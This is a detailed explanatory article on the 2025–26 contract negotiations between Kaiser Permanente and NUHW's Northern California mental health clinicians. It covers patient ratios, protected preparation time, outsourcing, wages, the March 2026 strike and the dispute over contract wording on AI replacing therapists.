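# The NUHW–Kaiser Permanente contract negotiations and the unfair labor practice strike of March 2026

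## The union, the employer and the contract that expired in September 2025

Kaiser Permanente, the health care company based in Oakland, California, negotiated a new labour contract with the National Union of Healthcare Workers (NUHW) for more than a year, starting in July 2025. The union represents about 2,400 of Kaiser's mental health and addiction medicine clinicians in Northern California. Their old contract expired on 30 September 2025. They still had no new contract on 18 March 2026, when they held a one-day strike. The union said Kaiser was using new technology, including artificial intelligence, to replace their work. Kaiser said this was false. The legal basis for the strike was a narrower charge that Kaiser had changed how it screens mental health patients without first bargaining over the change. By late November 2026, the clinicians had ratified a four-year contract with what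 NUHW called AI protections. The union said Kaiser had by then dropped demands that threatened layoffs, outsourcing and the replacement of therapists by AI.

### The clinicians and their employer

The bargaining unit includes psychologists, clinical social workers, marriage and family therapists and chemical dependency counsellors in the San Francisco Bay Area, the Sacramento region and the Central Valley. According to Insurance Journal's *2,400 Kaiser Mental Health Professionals Strike in California Over AI Concerns* (2026), they treat an estimated 4.6 million patients. That figure makes sense only as the number of people Kaiser covers in the region, because as a caseload it would be about 1,900 patients for each clinician.

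NUHW is a fairly small union, with 19,000 members in California and Hawaii in 2025. About a quarter of them, more than 4,700, were mental health professionals at Kaiser, split almost evenly between Northern and Southern California.

"Kaiser Permanente" is a shared name for several organisations. Kaiser Foundation Health Plan sells the coverage and answers to regulators for it. Kaiser Foundation Hospitals runs the hospitals. The Permanente Medical Group, a physicians' practice, delivers most of the care in Northern California. They bargain together in these talks, and a message to staff in the week of the strike was sent on behalf of personnel executives from the Health Plan and Hospitals as well as the Medical Group. Regulators, however, reached the two settlements described below with the Health Plan alone, and much of their complaint in both was that it had failed to supervise the medical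 groups.

Kaiser Permanente (2026) told its clinicians that it had raised the number of licensed mental health clinicians in Northern California by 25 percent in five years. By the union's counts, the unit also grew, from a little over 2,000 people in 2022 to about 2,400 in 2026.

### The 2022 strike and what it won

The contract that expired in 2025 had ended a ten-week strike. The clinicians walked out on 15 August 2022, most of a year after their previous agreement expired. In KQED's *Kaiser Mental Health Workers Approve New Contract, Ending 10-Week Strike* (2022), workers described burnout, colleagues leaving, and patients waiting as long as three months to see a therapist. Ilana Marcucci-Morris, a social worker in Oakland, blamed Kaiser for the staffing problem, saying the only shortage was of clinicians "that want to work for Kaiser".

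According to NUHW's *Northern California Kaiser therapists win major gains as strike concludes* (2022), the therapists had accepted Kaiser's wage offer before the strike began, so pay was not what kept them out. The final deal repeated that offer and added a year, with raises of 4 percent in the first year and 3 percent in each of the next three, plus two one-off payments of 1 percent. The strike changed how the work was organised.

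Darrell Steinberg, then mayor of Sacramento, mediated the final part of the negotiations. The two sides jointly announced a deal on 18 October 2022 (Kaiser Permanente, *KP and NUHW reach tentative agreement*, 2022), and union members approved it by 1,561 votes to 36. Kaiser put the number of therapists involved at nearly 2,000, so roughly four in five voted. The four-year contract was backdated to September 2021.

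Its main gain was more time for what the parties call indirect patient care: notes, emails and voicemails, treatment plans, and calls to social service agencies. Full-time therapists got nearly two more hours a week for this work, and by 2025 the union put the guaranteed total at seven hours. The time for a child's first assessment rose from 60 minutes to 90, and bilingual therapists' extra pay rose from $1 an hour to $1.50. Kaiser also agreed to hire more therapists and to work with therapists on a plan for crisis services at nearly all its clinics. The union's summary of the hiring pledge gave no number. One therapist told the Sacramento Bee that clinicians would know whether Kaiser was keeping the pledge by how often they could see each patient.

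The contract also set up five committees of managers and clinicians to recommend changes to Kaiser's model of care, including patient intake, child and family therapy and crisis care. Earlier committees had disappointed the therapists, but this time Kaiser had to carry out and fully fund the recommendations, and Steinberg agreed to help mediate if a committee deadlocked. Both sides therefore had experience with joint committees when Kaiser later offered one on AI, and the clinicians had reason to ask what powers it would have.

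Return visits were the other long-running concern. A therapist who takes on a new patient needs room in the calendar for that patient's later sessions, and these slip if first appointments fill the week. A California law that NUHW sponsored requires a follow-up session within ten business days unless the treating clinician judges that a longer wait would do no harm. The contract also sets a new-to-return ratio, which fixes how many of a clinician's appointments go to new patients and how many to existing ones. *Kaiser mental health therapists strike to uphold patient care* (Bechtel, 2026) reports that the union counts measures for timely follow-up among the gains of 2022. Open Minds, a trade publication, described a ratio of new to follow-up visits in the three-year contract of November 2015, which headed off a strike due to start the next day. The 2022 contract therefore probably kept or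 tightened an existing rule.

NUHW had most recently bargained with Kaiser in Southern California, where nearly 2,400 mental health workers went on strike in October 2024 and stayed out for 196 days. According to NUHW's *Kaiser Mental Health Professionals Vote to Ratify Four-Year Contract*, Kaiser did not bargain between late October and mid-January. Talks picked up only in the final two weeks, after eight workers had held a five-day hunger strike, with Steinberg again mediating, alongside Mark Ghaly, a former state health secretary. Members ratified the contract by 1,937 to 31, by NUHW's final count. It runs to 2028 and includes raises totaling 20 percent over four years, a new pension plan and some wording on artificial intelligence. It also guarantees five hours a week for work outside appointments, up from the two Kaiser had been giving. In *Kaiser mental health workers return after historic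 strike, citing gains and gaps*, de Marco of KPBS, the San Diego public broadcaster, reported the union's complaint that therapists still earned up to 50 percent less than physical and occupational therapists. The northern clinicians had two more guaranteed hours than their southern colleagues, and so more to lose, but their last contract had raised pay by only about 13 percent.

### Two settlements over access to care

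Kaiser entered the 2025 talks under a state settlement about its mental health care, and a federal settlement followed during the talks. Neither sets terms of employment, and NUHW is not a party to either. Both bear on the dispute because, like the contract, they cover who decides what care a patient gets and whether appointments are available to provide it.

The state's case against Kaiser arose partly from the 2022 strike. The California Department of Managed Health Care (DMHC), which regulates health plans, opened a survey of Kaiser's mental health services in May 2022, prompted in part by a 20 percent rise in complaints the year before. On 22 August, a week into the strike, it opened a second investigation, into whether Kaiser was still offering patients timely appointments, which state law requires even during a strike. In October 2023 DMHC (2023) announced a $200 million settlement.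 It included a $50 million fine, the largest the department had ever levied on a health plan. Kaiser pledged to spend the other $150 million over five years on behavioural health programmes for Californians in general, beyond what it already owed its own members.

The department had found that during the strike Kaiser cancelled appointments and in many cases did not offer ones that met the legal standards. It also found too few high-level treatment facilities in Kaiser's network, inadequate oversight of the medical groups, poor handling of grievances, and a failure to send patients outside the network when nobody inside it was available. Kaiser had to hire an outside consultant and rework its procedures in all these areas. In a statement carried by the Orange County Register, Kaiser conceded that during the survey period "we fell short of our members expectations and our own expectations",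 but it did not address whether it had broken the law. The repair work took longer than planned. DMHC's *Determination re Request for Consultation Period Extension* (2025) records that Kaiser gave notice in April 2025 of its intention to extend the settlement's consultation period.

The federal case rested on different statutes. The Employee Retirement Income Security Act (ERISA) requires those who run employers' benefit plans to deliver the benefits the plans describe. The Mental Health Parity and Addiction Equity Act bars plans from restricting mental health care more tightly than medical care. On 10 February 2026 the US Department of Labor announced that Kaiser would pay at least $28.3 million to members who had paid for care outside its network, plus a penalty of $2.8 million, half the amount the department had first assessed. Kaiser must also send the department quarterly and annual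 reports for two years.

Kaiser's admissions in the US Department of Labor's *Settlement Agreement and Release* are more specific than its public statements in 2023. Kaiser acknowledges that it at times failed in its duty to oversee the medical groups, and that it lacked the data to do so properly. It also acknowledges that clinicians "may have been permitted to rely" on scores from patient questionnaires when deciding how much care someone needed. It does not admit the central accusation, that it broke the parity law, and acknowledges only that the department has alleged this. The department agreed not to issue a letter of findings. Its press release refers to Kaiser's "failure to provide timely and appropriate access" as fact, but no federal ruling has established that failure.

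Several of Kaiser's promises in the agreement resemble what the clinicians were defending at the bargaining table. The treating clinician must make all decisions about the level and duration of care, and questionnaire scores may not be the sole basis for them. Kaiser must also develop a process to keep new patients off a clinician's schedule when taking them would push existing patients past the legal time limits. A new-to-return ratio has the same purpose. Kaiser must notify certain members about possible refunds. They include people who filled in an E-visit, its online mental health questionnaire, received self-help material with no contact details for booking an appointment, and then had no appointment within three months. The E-visit later became an issue in the dispute over triage.

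The two settlements are the source of a figure that appears often in the union's publicity. NUHW's *2400 Kaiser mental health therapists to strike on Wednesday March 18* (2026) refers to Kaiser paying "over $230 million in mental health penalties". The sum is correct, at about $231 million, but only roughly $53 million of it is fines and penalties. The rest is refunds to members and the spending pledge.

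The parties disagreed about what this record showed. A week before the contract expired, NUHW complained in *Therapists won't let Kaiser turn back the clock on mental health care* (2025) that Kaiser's negotiators had said they needed no help from therapists in complying with state mental health law, despite $54 million in state fines over a decade. Kaiser says in the federal agreement that it began a programme of "transformational change" before the state settlement and has already dealt with some of the failings. Under either account, the union had a reason for wanting the protections in a contract, because a regulator's monitoring ends after a set period and clinicians cannot enforce a settlement they did not sign.

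### The rules of bargaining

The National Labor Relations Act governs bargaining in most of the private sector. It requires employers and unions to meet at reasonable times and negotiate in good faith over wages, hours and other working conditions. Neither side has to accept a proposal or make a concession. An employer may press for terms that the union finds intolerable, as long as it is sincerely trying to reach an agreement.

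When a union contract expires, pay, schedules and most other conditions stay as they were until the two sides agree or reach a genuine deadlock, called an impasse. At an impasse, the employer may put its final offer into effect. The Supreme Court established the core of this rule in *NLRB v. Katz* in 1962, when it held that an employer who changes working conditions during negotiations has in effect refused to bargain. Some clauses do lapse because they depend on continuing consent, usually the promise not to strike and, for most new disputes, the duty to arbitrate. After 30 September 2025, the clinicians were therefore still entitled to their guaranteed hours and their appointment ratio, but any no-strike promise in the old contract had generally stopped binding them.

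Negotiators normally settle a contract one article at a time. Each settled article is a tentative agreement, as is the complete package, and nothing takes effect until the members vote to ratify the whole contract. The requirement to vote comes from the union's own rules or an agreement between the parties, not from the Act. In 2022, negotiators reached a deal in the early hours of 18 October, and members began voting that evening.

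Before a strike in health care, a union must also give the employer and the Federal Mediation and Conciliation Service at least ten days' written notice of the date and time, so that hospitals can arrange cover for patients. Workers who strike before the ten days are up can lose the Act's protection and be fired. NUHW announced the March 2026 strike on 4 March, fourteen days ahead. Such notice is particularly useful to Kaiser because the state had fined it over care that patients missed during the last strike in the region.

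The talks opened on 8 July 2025. By 31 July, the negotiators had reached two tentative agreements, the second on education leave and tuition reimbursement (Kaiser Permanente, *NUHW bargaining in Northern California*, 2025). They met again on 30 September, the day the contract expired. Kaiser Permanente (2025) reported one more tentative agreement from that session, on Article 14, which covers assistants. The articles on pay, patient ratios and time outside appointments were still open.

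## Kaiser's proposals on patient ratios, paid preparation time, outside providers and wages

Negotiators for Kaiser and NUHW met 29 times between 8 July 2025 and 12 March 2026, six days before the strike. They agreed on many smaller articles, but not on pay or the three changes Kaiser wanted most: an end to the new-to-return ratio, a new definition of indirect patient care time, and more freedom to send patients to therapists outside Kaiser. Kaiser proposed all three on 26 August 2025 and still wanted them when the clinicians walked out. Most of what the public knows about the sessions comes from bulletins that Kaiser sent its clinicians, so the account of who offered what is largely Kaiser's.

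### The sessions up to the strike

Thirteen of the sessions took place before the old contract expired. The early ones covered fairly routine matters. On 11 July the two teams mainly discussed hiring and exchanged proposals on probation and bereavement leave, according to Kaiser Permanente's *NUHW bargaining update in Northern California* (2025). They turned to harder subjects on 12 August, when Kaiser made its first wage offer and the union presented a proposal on job duties and workload. Kaiser Permanente (2025) told its staff that the teams had exchanged more than 50 proposals and counterproposals by early October. On 10 November they spent a morning checking what was still open and agreed on a list of 19 items. Kaiser Permanente (2025) told clinicians that it owed the next answer on nine and the union on ten.

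Just before the strike, the negotiators had reached at least eleven tentative agreements, most of them modest. Assistants, who are clinicians still working towards a state licence, got three years to obtain it instead of two and a half. In November the negotiators settled the grievance and arbitration procedure. Their most productive session was on 8 December, when they agreed on professional hours, the joint practice committees at each medical centre and the wage scales, but not on raises (Kaiser Permanente's *A productive 22nd NUHW bargaining session*, 2025). On 29 January 2026 Kaiser agreed to give clinicians its workplace violence policy, the safety plan for their building and its procedures for patients who pose a threat.

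Other union requests made less progress. NUHW wanted the contract to include stronger protections against discrimination. Kaiser replied that the law and its own policies already covered the subject, according to Kaiser Permanente's *NUHW bargaining sessions provide robust exchanges* (2025). The teams also discussed help with student loans. The old contract provided up to $2,500 a year for clinicians with a bachelor's or master's degree and up to $5,000 for those with a doctorate. In December Kaiser declined to reimburse licence fees.

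On 16 January 2026 Kaiser began to bargain by package, presenting what it called a comprehensive proposal, which combined the tentative agreements so far with a Kaiser position on every open item. Kaiser Permanente (2026) said the third such proposal, presented on 27 February, included the higher wage offer and a promise not to change the rules on on-call work. The packages tied the raises to the operational changes, and Kaiser said explicitly that there would be no deal without those changes.

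After the strike, two personnel executives complained in Kaiser Permanente's *Bargaining continues with key proposals on the table* (2026) that the union had neither countered the package nor "meaningfully engaged" on the three operational proposals. The first complaint may be fair, but the second is hard to reconcile with Kaiser's earlier bulletins. In Kaiser Permanente's *Progress continues in NUHW bargaining sessions* (2025), the company acknowledged that the union had moved from its original position on the ratio. NUHW then made new proposals in October and December on Article 28, the part of the contract that contains both the ratio and the rule on indirect time. Kaiser rejected one in November and said it remained firm. The union did engage on these protections, though it never accepted that they should be removed.

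### The ratio of new to returning patients

The expired contract, published as NUHW's *Integrated Behavioral Health Services Collective Bargaining Agreement*, required Kaiser to build each therapist's schedule with one new psychotherapy appointment for every five return appointments. The rule applied only to individual and family therapy in the psychiatry departments. It did not cover group sessions, addiction medicine, crisis work, triage or several specialist programmes.

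The ratio affects how much therapy Kaiser's own staff can give each patient, as well as how soon the next appointment comes. As a rough example, suppose a therapist has 30 one-hour appointments a week. At one to five, five appointments go to new patients and 25 to existing ones. To keep the caseload level, five patients must finish treatment each week, so the average patient gets five return visits. At one to three, the therapist would see seven or eight new patients a week, and the average would fall to three return visits unless some patients continued their treatment elsewhere.

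Kaiser proposed to abolish the ratio. It argued the same day that the ratio was a response to an earlier problem (Kaiser Permanente, 2025). When the state's ten-day rule for follow-up appointments took effect in 2022, Kaiser had trouble meeting it. The company said a larger network of outside therapists had since raised its rate of timely return appointments above what regulators require, but it gave no figures. It argued that a fixed ratio could now delay new patients for no benefit, and cited Southern California and its own programmes without a ratio as evidence that clinics could manage without one.

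In April 2026 Kaiser added that some patients need many individual sessions and others need few. This argument is weaker than the one about new patients' waits, because the ratio governs the therapist's calendar and would let one patient come twice and another twenty times. The ratio was also less rigid than Kaiser implied by calling it "static". In the expired contract, the union had conceded that Kaiser might need to modify it to give new patients the access that regulators demand.

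The union objected that without the ratio, patients would find it harder to get return appointments. Kaiser accepted a scheduling safeguard in the federal settlement of February 2026, which suggests that the Department of Labor also considered the matter unresolved. Kaiser would presumably say that such a safeguard makes a fixed ratio unnecessary.

### Time outside appointments

Kaiser's second proposal was the most technical, and its public description of it does not fit the expired contract.

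The contract in force in 2022 set this time at 15 percent, and Kaiser offered 18 percent. That October, Kaiser Permanente's *KP-NUHW Bargaining Update, Week of Oct. 10* described a new offer of 20 percent, tied to a commitment to see 30 patients a week. Under this offer, a 40-hour week would have included 7.5 hours of indirect time, including preparation for group therapy, and 2.5 hours of meetings.

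The contract that ended the strike kept indirect time at 20 percent and defined the hours to which that percentage applies. Managers start with the therapist's working week and subtract meetings, required training, case consultation, supervision of trainees, triage duty, psychological testing and the time set aside to prepare for groups. The remainder is "time available for patient care", and 20 percent of it is indirect time. In the contract's own example, a therapist who works 40 hours and spends two of them on meetings and consultation has 38 hours available, of which 7.6 are indirect and 30.4 are for patients. In a second example, subtracting five hours leaves 35, of which 7 are indirect, matching the weekly figure the union usually cites.

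Kaiser said in April that it would keep the 20 percent but change the definition. It argued that time with patients creates a need for notes and preparation but time in training or department meetings does not, so its proposal "simply closes that loophole". It said the reduction would be small in most cases.

For example, a therapist with a 40-hour week that includes three hours of department meetings was entitled to 7.4 hours of preparation time under the old contract, because Article 28 already excludes the meetings and 20 percent of the remaining 37 hours is 7.4. The change as Kaiser described it would therefore take nothing away from this therapist. Kaiser seems to have had in mind a small reduction, such as the 36 minutes the therapist would lose if the old entitlement were 20 percent of the whole week, or 8 hours.

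Something else must account for the reduction. Perhaps some clinics had been calculating the 20 percent on the full week, which was more generous than the text required, and Kaiser wanted to stop them. Or the new definition may have gone further than the message explained. The old contract gave therapists at least 30 extra minutes to prepare for each group, on top of their indirect time. If Kaiser meant to include this time in the 20 percent, as it had proposed in 2022, a therapist with three hours of meetings and two groups would go from 8.2 hours of protected time to 7.4. If it meant to calculate the 20 percent on appointment hours alone, the therapist in the first example would go from 7.4 hours to about 6.2. Both formulas are guesses, but they show that a new definition could cut protected time by roughly an hour without changing the percentage.

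Kaiser may have initially wanted a larger cut. In August 2025 it said its proposal would bring Northern California's allocation closer to that of Southern California, where the guarantee is five hours a week. It may have softened its position by April.

The union also worried about who would control the time. Under the expired contract, managers could not book patients into indirect time unless the therapist agreed. NUHW said in September 2025 that Kaiser's proposal would let managers do this without the therapist's agreement, "eviscerating" the seven hours. If that is right, the percentage matters much less, because a manager short of appointments could fill protected hours with patients. Kaiser, by contrast, said in August that therapists would have more discretion over how they managed their practice. In its longer defence in April, Kaiser discussed the percentage and the definition but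 not booking. Emma Olsen, a Kaiser psychologist in Vallejo, told Bechtel that the proposals would make it much harder to answer patients' messages, keep proper records and coordinate with their other clinicians.

Fairly small amounts of time mattered to Kaiser because they add up across many therapists. If 1,000 full-time therapists each spent one more hour a week with patients, Kaiser would gain 1,000 patient hours. At 30.4 patient hours per therapist, that is the weekly work of about 33 additional therapists, at no extra cost in salaries. It is less certain that this would be a real gain, because therapists who cannot finish their notes in paid hours tend to finish them in unpaid hours or leave.

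### Outside providers and the question of layoffs

The third proposal, which Kaiser called "Model of Care and Patient Access", alarmed the union most. Kaiser told staff in *Key proposals reintroduced at NUHW bargaining* (2025) that outside providers already saw about half of its mental health patients in the region.

The old contract let Kaiser send patients to outside providers at its discretion when it had no appointment within the legal time limits, or when a clinic had been unable to keep to the one-to-five ratio for more than a month. If a clinic was unable to keep to the ratio for more than three months, Kaiser was supposed to adjust its staffing, unless the cause was temporary. Kaiser could not eliminate union positions as a result of outside referrals made to restore the ratio.

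Kaiser wanted to remove these limits. In its March 2026 message, it referred to using the external network "without constraint". It argued that demand for mental health care was rising faster than the supply of clinicians, that patients' preferences varied, and that it could not predict what model of care it would need in four years. NUHW said Kaiser was also seeking to abolish the joint model-of-care committees created in 2022, so clinicians would have lost a say in the model as Kaiser gained freedom to change it.

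The union read the proposal as a plan, or at least permission, to outsource whole parts of the mental health service and lay off the staff who provided them. In its account of the strike, NUHW said Kaiser wanted "unilateral authority" to do this and noted that the proposal specified severance packages.

According to Kaiser Permanente's *Bargaining continues during 16th session* (2025), Kaiser originally proposed three months of severance pay and health benefits for anyone who lost their job in a reduction in force, and in October it raised this to four months for people with at least 20 years of service. These terms alone prove little, because Kaiser could already lay clinicians off under the expired contract, provided it gave the union 60 days' notice, negotiated over the effects and generally went by seniority. That contract entitled clinicians to only two weeks' notice or two weeks' pay,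 so three months would have been an improvement. NUHW also had a severance proposal, which it revised in January (Kaiser Permanente's *Bargaining continues in 25th session since July 2025*, 2026).

Kaiser put its layoff terms in the same proposal as its terms on outside providers. The old contract dealt with layoffs separately, in Article 11. When the union tried to bargain over that article in November, Kaiser Permanente (2025) answered that its model-of-care proposal already covered the subject. A clinician who read in that proposal that Kaiser could refer patients out freely, and then read what employees would receive if they lost their jobs, could easily connect the two.

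None of this shows that Kaiser intended to lay anyone off. It had more than 100 vacancies for licensed clinicians in the region in October 2025. But a four-year contract sets out what an employer may do, including under future managers and budgets, so the union was right to judge the language by what it allowed. Kaiser replied in April that its record on employment and retention "speaks for itself". A guarantee that outside referrals would not eliminate union jobs would have addressed the fear more directly.

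NUHW and Kaiser disagree about whether staffing has fallen or risen. On 23 September 2025, NUHW said Kaiser employed fewer therapists than a year earlier. On 2 October, Kaiser said it employed more, reporting that its licensed mental health clinicians in Northern California had increased from 2,887 on 31 March 2024 to 2,990 on 31 March 2025, or by 3.6 percent.

Both statements could be true. Kaiser's count ended six months before the union's claim. It also covered a different group, since 2,990 is nearly 600 more than the number of people in the bargaining unit. The unit leaves out supervisors, administrators and researchers, and it includes some people without a licence. The union had a reasonable basis for its own count, because the contract required Kaiser to send it a monthly list of people who had joined or left, but the union did not publish the figures. Neither side counted hours,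 which would measure capacity better than the number of people.

Outside providers see half the patients, and that share is more useful than either headcount. It supports Kaiser's point that it could not meet its legal duties with employed therapists alone, since 103 extra clinicians could hardly replace a network of that size. But Kaiser reached that share under a contract that restricted its use of outside providers. Because the old limits had evidently not prevented outsourcing on that scale, it is harder to see why Kaiser needed to remove them, and understandable that the union expected the share to grow if it did.

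### Wages and the cost of delay

Kaiser's first wage offer, on 12 August 2025, was 17 percent over four years. NUHW had not yet replied in late September, when Kaiser Permanente's *Bargaining continues with meaningful exchange of proposals* (2025) told clinicians that the offer would keep them among the best paid in their field in Northern California. NUHW countered on 30 September, but Kaiser's report of the counter omitted the union's figure, so it is hard to tell how far apart the sides were on pay. Kaiser raised its offer to 17.5 percent on 16 January 2026 (Kaiser Permanente's *First session in 2026 aimed at forward momentum and progress*, 2026), and the offer was still 17.5 percent in August.

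Kaiser offered raises of 5 percent on ratification, 4.5 percent in October 2026, and 4 percent in both October 2027 and October 2028, or about 18.7 percent compounded. In *NUHW bargaining next steps* (2026), Kaiser Permanente calculated that a full-time clinician with a master's degree and seven years' experience could earn about $36,000 more a year by October 2028. That figure includes step increases, the raises for length of service already in the pay scale, so the new offer accounts for only some of it.

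Other Kaiser workers won larger raises. In April 2026 unions in the Alliance of Health Care Unions, a multistate coalition that bargains with Kaiser, ratified 52 contracts covering more than 61,000 people. Kaiser Permanente's *Alliance unions ratify new contracts* (2026) put the raises at 21.5 percent over the life of the contracts. A longer contract does not seem to explain the difference. WSWS's *25,000 Kaiser healthcare workers carry out one-day strike* (2026), an article on a socialist news site highly critical of the unions, gives the term as four years for the largest group of strikers in the Alliance, the same length Kaiser proposed to NUHW.

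The raises also came sooner. Kaiser said 16 of the 21.5 points would arrive within the first two years, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *31,000 Kaiser workers begin open-ended strike*, while the first two raises in the NUHW offer came to 9.5 points. The clinicians would have been about six and a half points behind at the halfway mark and four points behind by the end.

During its dispute with NUHW's Southern California members, Kaiser offered them raises of 5, 5, 4 and 4 percent, according to Kaiser Permanente's *Details of our current offer to NUHW in Southern California*. They settled for 20 percent after more than six months on strike. Kaiser first offered the Alliance the 21.5 percent raise in early October 2025, and Alliance workers struck twice, once for five weeks, before ratifying contracts with the same figure. Strikes at Kaiser have sometimes changed the general raise and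 sometimes not, although they can win other things.

The date of an agreement mattered almost as much to the northern clinicians as the size of the raises, because Kaiser refused to make the raises retroactive to 30 September 2025, when the old contract ended. Kaiser wrote in *An update on contract negotiations* (2026) that the longer an agreement took, the longer clinicians would wait for their money. By August 2026 it estimated that a full-time clinician with a master's degree and seven years' experience had missed up to $5,900 by not having one of its earlier offers in place. That is about $590 a month over ten months.

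This was a change from the 2022 agreement, which also came about a year after the previous contract expired but included a payment in place of back pay. Full-time staff got $6,300, part-time staff $5,000 and those who worked by the day $2,400. During the 2022 strike, Kaiser Permanente had offered the same sums on condition that the union call the strike off, and had warned that union leaders were passing up the money. The strike went on for weeks, and members got the payment anyway. Clinicians who remembered this had some reason to doubt that the refusal in 2026 was final.

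Refusing back pay puts pressure only on the members, who lose income with every month that passes while Kaiser saves that money. But waiting also had a disadvantage for Kaiser, because until there was a deal or an impasse, the clinicians kept the rules that it wanted to end.

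## The contract language on artificial intelligence

NUHW proposed a new contract provision on technology, including artificial intelligence, in the first week of bargaining in July 2025. Kaiser did not respond until 19 September. Over the following months, the disagreement narrowed to a few words about the purpose of new technology. Kaiser was willing to write that it was meant to support clinicians, but would not write that it was not meant to replace them.

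### From the first proposal to the strike

According to NUHW's summary, the July proposal would require Kaiser to work with the union when it introduced new technology and would add safeguards to the contract against AI replacing members' jobs. In a message to staff on the day it replied, Kaiser Permanente described its counterproposal as a commitment to "communicating and discussing" new technology that materially affects clinicians or the way they practise. NUHW told members the next day that the counterproposal gave Kaiser "sole discretion" over any technological change, even one that eliminated jobs.

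Both descriptions could be accurate, because an employer can promise to discuss a new tool and still keep the final decision. But if the union read the text correctly, the offer was worse for clinicians than no technology clause, because a union that grants an employer sole discretion over new tools may give up its right to bargain over them.

In an undated bulletin, NUHW reported "some movement" from Kaiser on technology but said Kaiser still rejected wording it had accepted in Southern California that spring. The bulletin probably dates from October, since it announces agreement on committee guidelines that Kaiser said were still being negotiated on 3 October. On 13 November Kaiser stood by its latest proposal, a letter of understanding (a side agreement attached to the contract). It told staff that under this letter new technology "is intended to support clinicians in their work". NUHW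 countered the same day with a package covering technology and telecommuting.

In February 2026, NUHW (2026) published a comparison of the two sides' positions. The union wrote that under its own technology proposal, AI would assist therapists, not replace them. It described Kaiser as wanting "flexibility to replace therapists with A.I.", but the words "replace therapists with A.I." are the union's interpretation of Kaiser's position.

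NUHW often retold an exchange in which therapists on its bargaining committee asked whether Kaiser's refusal foreshadowed layoffs. According to the union's strike announcement, Kaiser's officials answered that they wanted "flexibility". The autumn bulletin, written the day after a session, is fairer to Kaiser because it also reports the officials saying they had no immediate plans to replace therapists with technology, which the strike announcement left out. Ilana Marcucci-Morris, an Oakland social worker on the bargaining committee, gave a similar account in KQED's *Is AI Coming for Your Therapist's Job?*, from early 2026. She said Kaiser's negotiators denied any such intention, but when the union asked them to put the denial in the contract, they replied that they could not predict the future.

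All three accounts come from the union's side. They are believable because Kaiser constantly used the word "flexibility" in its own bulletins, but it may have wanted to keep the option open without planning to use it. Two days before the strike, Kaiser Permanente (2026) called the claim that it intended to replace clinicians with AI "categorically untrue" and accused the union of making assumptions about its technology counterproposal. It said it had doubled its mental health workforce in ten years and had never made a reduction in force among mental health clinicians in Northern California. That is a good record, although most of it predates the tools that worried the union.

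### What the Southern California clause requires

Negotiators signed the southern contract on 8 May 2025, exactly two months before the northern talks opened. When members ratified it, NUHW announced the raises, the pension and the guaranteed hours but did not mention the AI wording.

In Article 29 of the signed contract, NUHW's *Collective Bargaining Agreement* (2026), both parties acknowledge that the purpose of using new technology "is not intended to replace, but to assist" clinicians as they care for patients. The union usually quotes the clause as stating that the technology "is not to replace but to assist" therapists, which means much the same. Both versions state the technology's purpose without forbidding Kaiser to do anything.

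Other parts of Article 29 are firmer. Kaiser must notify the union before it introduces or modifies technology that materially affects clinicians' working conditions and practice. If the union asks, Kaiser must also involve a joint steering committee to ensure that the technology is introduced "in a manner consistent with these principles". The article also provides that new technology will not jeopardise anyone's licence, which matters to therapists who are responsible for notes that software drafted. The committee has limited power. For behavioural health it has four managers and four union members, with no procedure for breaking a tie. It makes recommendations and may not reduce any right that Kaiser has under the contract.

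Those rights include layoffs, subject to rules on notice and seniority. Article 11 also lets Kaiser change its model of care in its "sole discretion" and provides severance pay if the use of outside providers eliminates jobs. Kaiser was proposing the same wording for the northern contract. In July 2026 NUHW (2026) told San Francisco's supervisors that Kaiser was demanding this discretion "for the first time", which can be true only of the northern contract. In the northern negotiations, the union wanted the AI clause from the southern contract, and Kaiser wanted the model-of-care article.

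The difference between a statement of purpose and a ban on layoffs would matter most in arbitration. Under the southern contract, the union can take an unresolved grievance to an outside arbitrator. The arbitrator's decision binds both sides but may not add to, modify or subtract from the contract's terms.

Suppose Kaiser introduced a chatbot to support patients between sessions and laid off 20 therapists six months later. If Kaiser had given no notice, or had refused to involve the committee, the arbitrator could easily find a violation. The arbitrator would probably order Kaiser to give notice and consult, and might suspend the chatbot in the meantime.

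The layoffs themselves would be harder to challenge. The union would have to show that Kaiser adopted the chatbot to replace people, and Kaiser would answer that it wanted to help patients sooner. Even an arbitrator who believed the union would have to base an order reinstating 20 people on language that only acknowledges a purpose, in a contract that elsewhere permits layoffs. The union could cite the phrase about acting consistently with "these principles" to support such an order, but that argument would probably fail.

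A ban might read: "Kaiser shall not lay off any clinician, or reduce any clinician's hours, as a result of new technology." The arbitrator would then decide only whether the technology caused the layoffs, regardless of Kaiser's purpose. If it did, the usual remedy would be reinstatement with back pay. The northern clinicians' expired contract already had a rule of this type, which barred Kaiser from eliminating union jobs through certain outside referrals. Even with a ban, Kaiser could shrink the workforce by not replacing therapists who leave.

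NUHW oversold the southern wording by telling members in the autumn that it "would not allow management to use technology, including AI, to replace therapists". The clause guarantees them a warning and a meeting. It also gives the union a signed statement that it could use against Kaiser in public or in a later grievance, which has some value but much less than job security.

### Kaiser's reasons for refusing

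If the southern clause is this weak, Kaiser's refusal to sign it again is harder to explain. Kaiser gave its reasons on 2 April 2026, two weeks after the strike. It wrote that laws, regulations and technology change, and that it had to be able to adapt as the science of mental health and its members' expectations evolved. It said it was "simply not prudent or productive" to accept contract language that limited this ability. Kaiser also repeated that AI does not make medical or care decisions, and said AI could help clinicians by reducing administrative work.

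This is a reasonable argument against a ban, because AI changes a lot in four years and nobody could list in 2026 the tools that a mental health clinic might want by the end of the decade. But it is a poor argument against the southern wording, which Kaiser had accepted in a contract that runs until September 2028. Southern California faces the same changes in science and technology, and Kaiser did not explain in its message why the north needed different treatment.

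Kaiser reached an agreement on AI in its 2025 negotiations with the Alliance of Health Care Unions, so it did not object to contract language on the subject in general. MIT Sloan's *Negotiating to Work in Partnership on AI* (2026) calls the agreement a landmark. Terms published by UNAC/UHCP (2026), a union of nurses and other health professionals, provide for a joint task force to discuss large technology projects, help with problems in introducing them and identify training needs. Such terms give workers a part in the process but do not promise them any particular outcome.

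One possible explanation is that the language carried more risk for Kaiser in Northern California than in Southern California. In the north, NUHW was already contesting Kaiser's new system for screening patients, which relied partly on online questionnaires, in a pending arbitration and before regulators. A signed statement that technology was not meant to replace clinicians would have given the union another argument in the next dispute of that kind. Kaiser has not given this as a reason.

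Kaiser stated in a heading of its message before the strike that AI "cannot replace mental health clinicians". At the first bargaining session after the strike, on 25 March, the union added that sentence to a revised proposal, alongside the southern language. NUHW told members that Kaiser should put its public statements in the contract if it meant them.

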